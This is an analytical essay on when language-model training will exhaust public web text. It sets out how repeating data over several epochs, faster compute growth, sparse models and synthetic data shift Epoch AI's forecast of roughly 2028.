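Developers repeat chosen sources because good text of those kinds is already scarce. Forecasters have tried to estimate when public text as a whole will become scarce too. Training on all of it four times delays the shortage by only about two years, and the best-known forecast already includes a delay of roughly that size.

### How much text there is

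That forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power, data and money behind AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text people have written and when a single training run would use all of it. The figures here come from their heavily revised 2024 version.

The team estimated that Google's search index contains 250 billion pages. Pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, hold about 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes about 4 bytes. Together, these figures give about 440 trillion tokens. The published median is 510 trillion because the team entered each number as a range. The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mainly because the page count could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

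As a check, they also estimated how much text people write. Internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and the yearly amounts add up to about 3,100 trillion. That total includes closed platforms, so it is an upper limit for the open web.

Much of this text is too poor to train on. The team concluded from earlier filtering experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without losing much performance. A fifth of 510 trillion is roughly 100 trillion unique tokens.

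The last adjustment is for repetition. The 2023 experiments suggested that repeating text could multiply its value by 3 to 15. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top figure to 5 because reaching 15 would take far more epochs than developers normally run. A multiplier of about 4 turns 100 trillion unique tokens into the paper's 400 trillion effective tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the same work, gives a multiplier of 2 to 5 and a stock of 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

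### A date that moved by four years

In 2024 the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The forecast combines this trend with a second projection, based on future compute and 20 training tokens per parameter. In the median case, a single training run uses the whole stock of data in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10^28 operations.

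The 2022 version had expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from curated sources such as books and papers. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the change in its forecast. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Accounting for repeated training on the same text raised it by a further factor of 2 to 5.

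A training set that grows 2.4-fold a year takes 1.8 years to grow fivefold and 0.8 years to double. Repetition therefore accounts for one or two of the four years by which the forecast date of the shortage moved, and better filtering for about two.

Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so multiplying it by four to account for repeats counts them twice. Without repetition, the stock is about 100 trillion tokens, which training datasets would reach around the end of 2026 on the 2024 trend.

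Developers have also already used some of this allowance, since many of them repeat their best sources. Epoch's records of dataset size would not show this repetition, because they count each piece of data once, however often a model trains on it (Our World in Data, 2026). If a developer went from one pass over the same text to four, the recorded size of its dataset would stay the same.

### Where the figures stand in 2026

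Epoch AI lists 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024, and a year later 30 trillion for Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. The forecast's trend implied about 24 trillion for 2025, so the largest training sets were slightly ahead of it. Epoch also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that figure is probably an artefact of the estimation method, because the smaller gpt-oss model released the same day is listed at 23 trillion. Developers who publish their totals have not gone much further since. Poolside, for example, trained its 2026 models on just over 30 trillion tokens.

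Epoch's estimates of dataset growth vary. They are 2.4-fold a year in the 2024 paper, 2.7-fold for frontier models in *AI in 2030*, and 3.7-fold for language models in general in the list of models. At these rates, datasets growing from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion between late 2026 and autumn 2027.

Compute trends suggest a slightly later date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The forecast's 5 × 10^28 is a hundred times more, a level that fivefold annual growth would reach in mid-2028.

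Epoch's median of 2028 therefore still looks reasonable. Its September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, gives the same range as before for the stock of data, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, and says that frontier runs could use all of it before 2030.

### From epochs to years

Suppose a developer has just enough text for one compute-optimal pass, and its compute keeps growing. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, so if parameters and tokens grow in proportion, compute rises with the square of the tokens. Four passes over the text provide four times the training tokens, for a model four times as large, and the run takes 16 times the compute. If the developer's compute grows fourfold a year, it will reach that level in two years.

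In the 2023 formula, repeated text can never be worth more than about 16 fresh passes. That ceiling corresponds to 16², or 256, times the compute, which is four years at the same pace. Other growth rates give these delays:

| Growth in training compute per year | Delay from four passes | Delay at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 8.2 years | 16.5 years |
| 2.5-fold | 3.0 years | 6.1 years |
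| 4-fold | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 5-fold | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |

Fivefold annual growth is the current trend, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The slower rates could apply later, because the total capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can outpace it only by using a larger share of the chips or running for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year and will reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stop lengthening, fivefold growth becomes about 3.6-fold, and four passes over the data delay the shortage by 2.2 years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that the largest data centres take years to build.

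The four-pass column is fairly reliable if the 2023 formula is about right. Four passes over the same data are worth 3.7 passes over fresh data, which shortens the delay at fivefold growth by only a month. The ceiling column is much less certain. Refits of the formula put the ceiling at about 9 to 40 passes, which means a delay of 2.7 to 4.6 years at fivefold growth, and no developer could reach that ceiling.

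The formula of Qin and colleagues gives a much shorter delay. Extrapolated to a model with 100 billion parameters, it implies that all further epochs together are equivalent to only a quarter of a pass over fresh data, which would delay the shortage by about three months.

Progress in pretraining would continue after any of these delays, because a developer can keep enlarging the model while the text stays the same. Epoch AI estimated that the gains from this could equal those from up to 100-fold more ordinary scaling before levelling off. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the limit is about 56-fold. Both figures assume that a very large model doesn't overfit.

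### More tokens for each parameter

Many models now train on far more than the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, which brings the shortage forward. Epoch AI calculated that developers would exhaust the stock by 2027 instead of 2028 if they used five times that ratio, and by 2025 if they used a hundred times that ratio.

Sparse models, or mixtures of experts, also need more text. Their compute depends only on their active parameters, the ones that process a given token. *Slowdown after 2028* (Nesov, 2025) cites a study that found the best number of tokens per active parameter was about three times that of an ordinary model when one parameter in 8 was active, and six times when one in 32 was. Llama 3's developers had measured a best ratio of about 40 for an ordinary model, so Nesov uses 120 for the first case and 240 for the second.

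With r tokens per active parameter, one pass over U unique tokens takes 6U²/r operations. For 100 trillion unique tokens, this gives:

| Tokens per active parameter | Operations for one pass | Operations for four passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 × 10^27 | 4.8 × 10^28 |
| 120 | 5 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^27 |
| 240 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^27 |

At 120 tokens per active parameter, a run with as much compute as Grok 4's would already need all 100 trillion tokens. At 240, the shortage comes a year and a half earlier than at 20. But in every row, four passes over the data allow 16 times as much compute as one pass, so they delay the shortage by the same 1.7 years.

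The delay is shorter if the model stays the same size, because all extra compute then goes into more tokens. Four passes then allow only four times the compute, or about 10 months of compute growth.

### What better data efficiency would add

If the fivefold gain that Kim and colleagues estimated held at the scale of leading models, the same data would support 25 times as much compute, or two years of growth at fivefold a year. A tenfold gain would support 100 times as much, or 2.9 years of growth.

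The fivefold gain comes on top of ordinary repetition, but the tenfold gain that Q Labs reported includes it. Four epochs with a single model account for a factor of 4, so the ensemble added a factor of only 2.5, which would delay the forecast shortage by about 14 months.

Both estimates also leave out the compute that the methods require. The largest ensemble in the Stanford study, trained for 16 epochs, would take about 11,000 times as much compute as a compute-optimal single pass over the same text. At the current rate, compute takes almost six years to grow that much. A developer who first ran short of text in 2028 would therefore not have enough compute for the same recipe until about 2034, though simpler versions, such as averaging a few models, would be feasible much sooner.

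### A forecast with repetition built in

Epoch includes repetition in its estimate of the stock of text, while Nesov's 2025 post factors it into the design of each year's model, which makes the effects of a shortage easier to see. The post estimates that a sparse model trained in 2026 with 4 × 10^27 operations would need 400 trillion tokens, while developers had disclosed training sets of 36 trillion to 40 trillion. Five passes over a set that size would supply up to 200 trillion, which Nesov considered almost enough. A run of 5 × 10^28 operations in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes over 100 trillion, and Nesov doubted that this would work well.

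A year later, Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, assumed 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text, and divided any shortfall equally between more epochs and a larger model. For example, if a run needs nine times as many tokens as are available, the developer trains for three epochs and makes the model three times larger, which keeps the compute the same.

| Year | Operations | Tokens needed | Epochs | Active parameters | Total parameters |
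|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 350 trillion | 1.3 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 900 trillion | 2.1 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 1,800 trillion | 2.9 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 3,000 trillion | 3.9 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Nesov forecasts that the data shortage will start in 2027 but does not predict a year when pretraining will stop improving models. Nesov estimates that with enough data, the 2028 model would have 30 times the effective compute of the 2026 one, and guesses that the shortage might reduce this to 20 times. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, the difference amounts to about three months of growth. Nesov expects the shortage to matter more after 2028, with a smaller improvement from 2028 to 2031 than from 2026 to 2028, partly because text is scarce and partly because compute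 grows more slowly.

The main uncertainty is how much the total number of parameters matters. For the 2031 model, Chai and Xiong's formula gives a tolerable penalty for repetition of about 0.014 bits per byte if only active parameters count, but a ruinous one of about 0.5 if all parameters do. Xue and colleagues' mixture of experts overfitted heavily, which suggests that inactive parameters matter too. But the formula comes from far smaller models that were not sparse, so neither figure is a prediction. Nobody has published measurements of how repetition affects sparse models near this size.

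One commenter on the 2025 post argued that a training set of tens of trillions of tokens already contains many explanations of the same ideas in different words. Twenty explanations of the Schrödinger equation may teach a model little more than ten explanations read twice, so exact repeats might lose their value sooner in very large training sets. A reply pointed out that ordinary scaling laws already account for this redundancy, since they are based on real text, and that new text keeps helping however unoriginal it is. The reply addresses the value of new text, but not whether repeats lose their value sooner. Experiments on small models have given conflicting results on whether larger training sets can be usefully repeated for more epochs or fewer.

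### Who expects a slowdown

When the 2024 forecast came out, Fortune (2024) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, one of its authors, thought AI might struggle to keep up its pace after using up the supply of human writing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data", and Elon Musk has claimed that developers have already used up all the human data for training their models. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes both and rejects the idea, noting that almost all of these models learned from the public web.

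Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and it would gravely violate users' privacy. At fivefold growth, any new source would have to double the supply to delay the shortage by 10 months.

One commenter on the LessWrong post *The data wall is important* argued that developers would run out of money before data, because repetition makes public text sufficient for training runs costing $100 billion. In a 2025 post, Nesov predicted that the two limits would arrive together, around 2028. If AI had not become a huge commercial success by then, spending would stop growing and compute would rise only 1.4-fold a year. The shortage of text would then matter less in any one year, because four passes over the data would cover eight years of growth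 in compute, but progress in pretraining would already be slow.

Others expect developers to use their growing compute to get more out of the same text. Ni and colleagues argue that data becomes the limit because web text grows roughly linearly while compute grows exponentially, and they propose training longer on the existing text. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2.5 each year. Some of that improvement comes from better use of data, but they don't know how much. Better use of data could offset the shortage indefinitely if it accounts for most of the improvement, but if it accounts for little, data efficiency would have to improve far more than it has so far.

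Epoch AI itself expects developers to get past the shortage with other kinds of data. Its 2024 study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, such a run needs about 820 trillion tokens, roughly 2.7 times the effective stock of 300 trillion. According to The Decoder, the study found that images, video and audio could roughly triple the supply, which would be just enough, and treated data as the most uncertain of the limits it examined. A year later, *AI in 2030* suggested a tenfold increase or more, but acknowledged that nobody knows how much text a video is equivalent to.

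Text written by models is the other large source of training data. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or tens of trillions of tokens a year. Synthetic text has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning needs even less human writing. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek turned human-written problems totaling tens of millions of tokens into trillions of tokens of training data for its R1 model.

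The disagreement is therefore about whether skills learned in fields where a program can check the answers carry over widely to other fields. If they do, the stock of human text matters much less. If they don't, developers still need new writing in law, history or everyday conversation, and repetition delays the shortage by only the few years in the table.

### What progress up to late 2026 can show

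The first forecast's date of 2024 passed without a slowdown in progress. Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The later forecast is about when a training run will use all the text, so continued improvement doesn't refute it. Epoch said in 2024 that using up the text would not necessarily halt progress.

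Nor does it show that repetition has worked, because too many other things changed. Training compute kept growing fivefold a year, and developers found ways to improve models without much larger pretraining runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, as saying that pretraining is not dead but is on hold while reasoning methods catch up. If companies held back their largest pretraining runs because reasoning methods brought larger gains, they needed less text than the forecast assumed, regardless of how well repetition works.

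The text itself improved too. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* attributes most of the progress to the text, based on a study that used a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. The study was small, but it shows how easily an outsider could mistake better filtering for a benefit of repetition, since developers tend to repeat the pages that pass the strictest filters. *A Stargate for Data* by Will DePue attributes much of the past year's visible progress, such as OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity, to text and reinforcement-learning tasks that companies collected or built for specific purposes.

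Measuring how much repetition contributes would require training a second large model on fresh text with the same compute, and no leading company has published such a comparison.

### Where text is already scarce

A single worldwide date for a data shortage hides large differences between languages. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese, according to figures in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If usable text were divided in the same way, there would be about 1.3 trillion unique tokens in Chinese and 50 trillion in English. These estimates are rough because shares of web content may not match shares of tokens, and much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners don't share it with other developers.

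If a developer wants a tenth of a training mix to be Chinese, a run of 36 trillion tokens requires 2.8 passes over the Chinese text. A run of 300 trillion requires 23, more than the 15 to 20 passes that worked best for scarce German text in the experiments on mixtures. English could fill 80% of the larger run in fewer than five passes.

Chinese developers can still build strong general models, because they also train on text in other languages. By this estimate, the Chinese web could supply only a small part of Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. The shortage is more likely to affect how well models answer questions about Chinese law, medicine or local affairs, which text in other languages covers less well. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training sets for fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and finance by 2028. Meanwhile, Stan reports that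 publishers are adding terms that forbid AI training on their work.

Some fields are short of text in every language, and Ni and colleagues name mathematics, medicine and high-quality code. The mathematical web collection in the Stanford experiments held 73 billion tokens. A developer would need about 49 passes over it to supply a tenth of a 36-trillion-token training run, but the best number of passes for mathematics in one set of mixture experiments was 5 or 6. At this scale, repetition can supply only a small part of the missing text, and developers have to write, buy or generate the rest.
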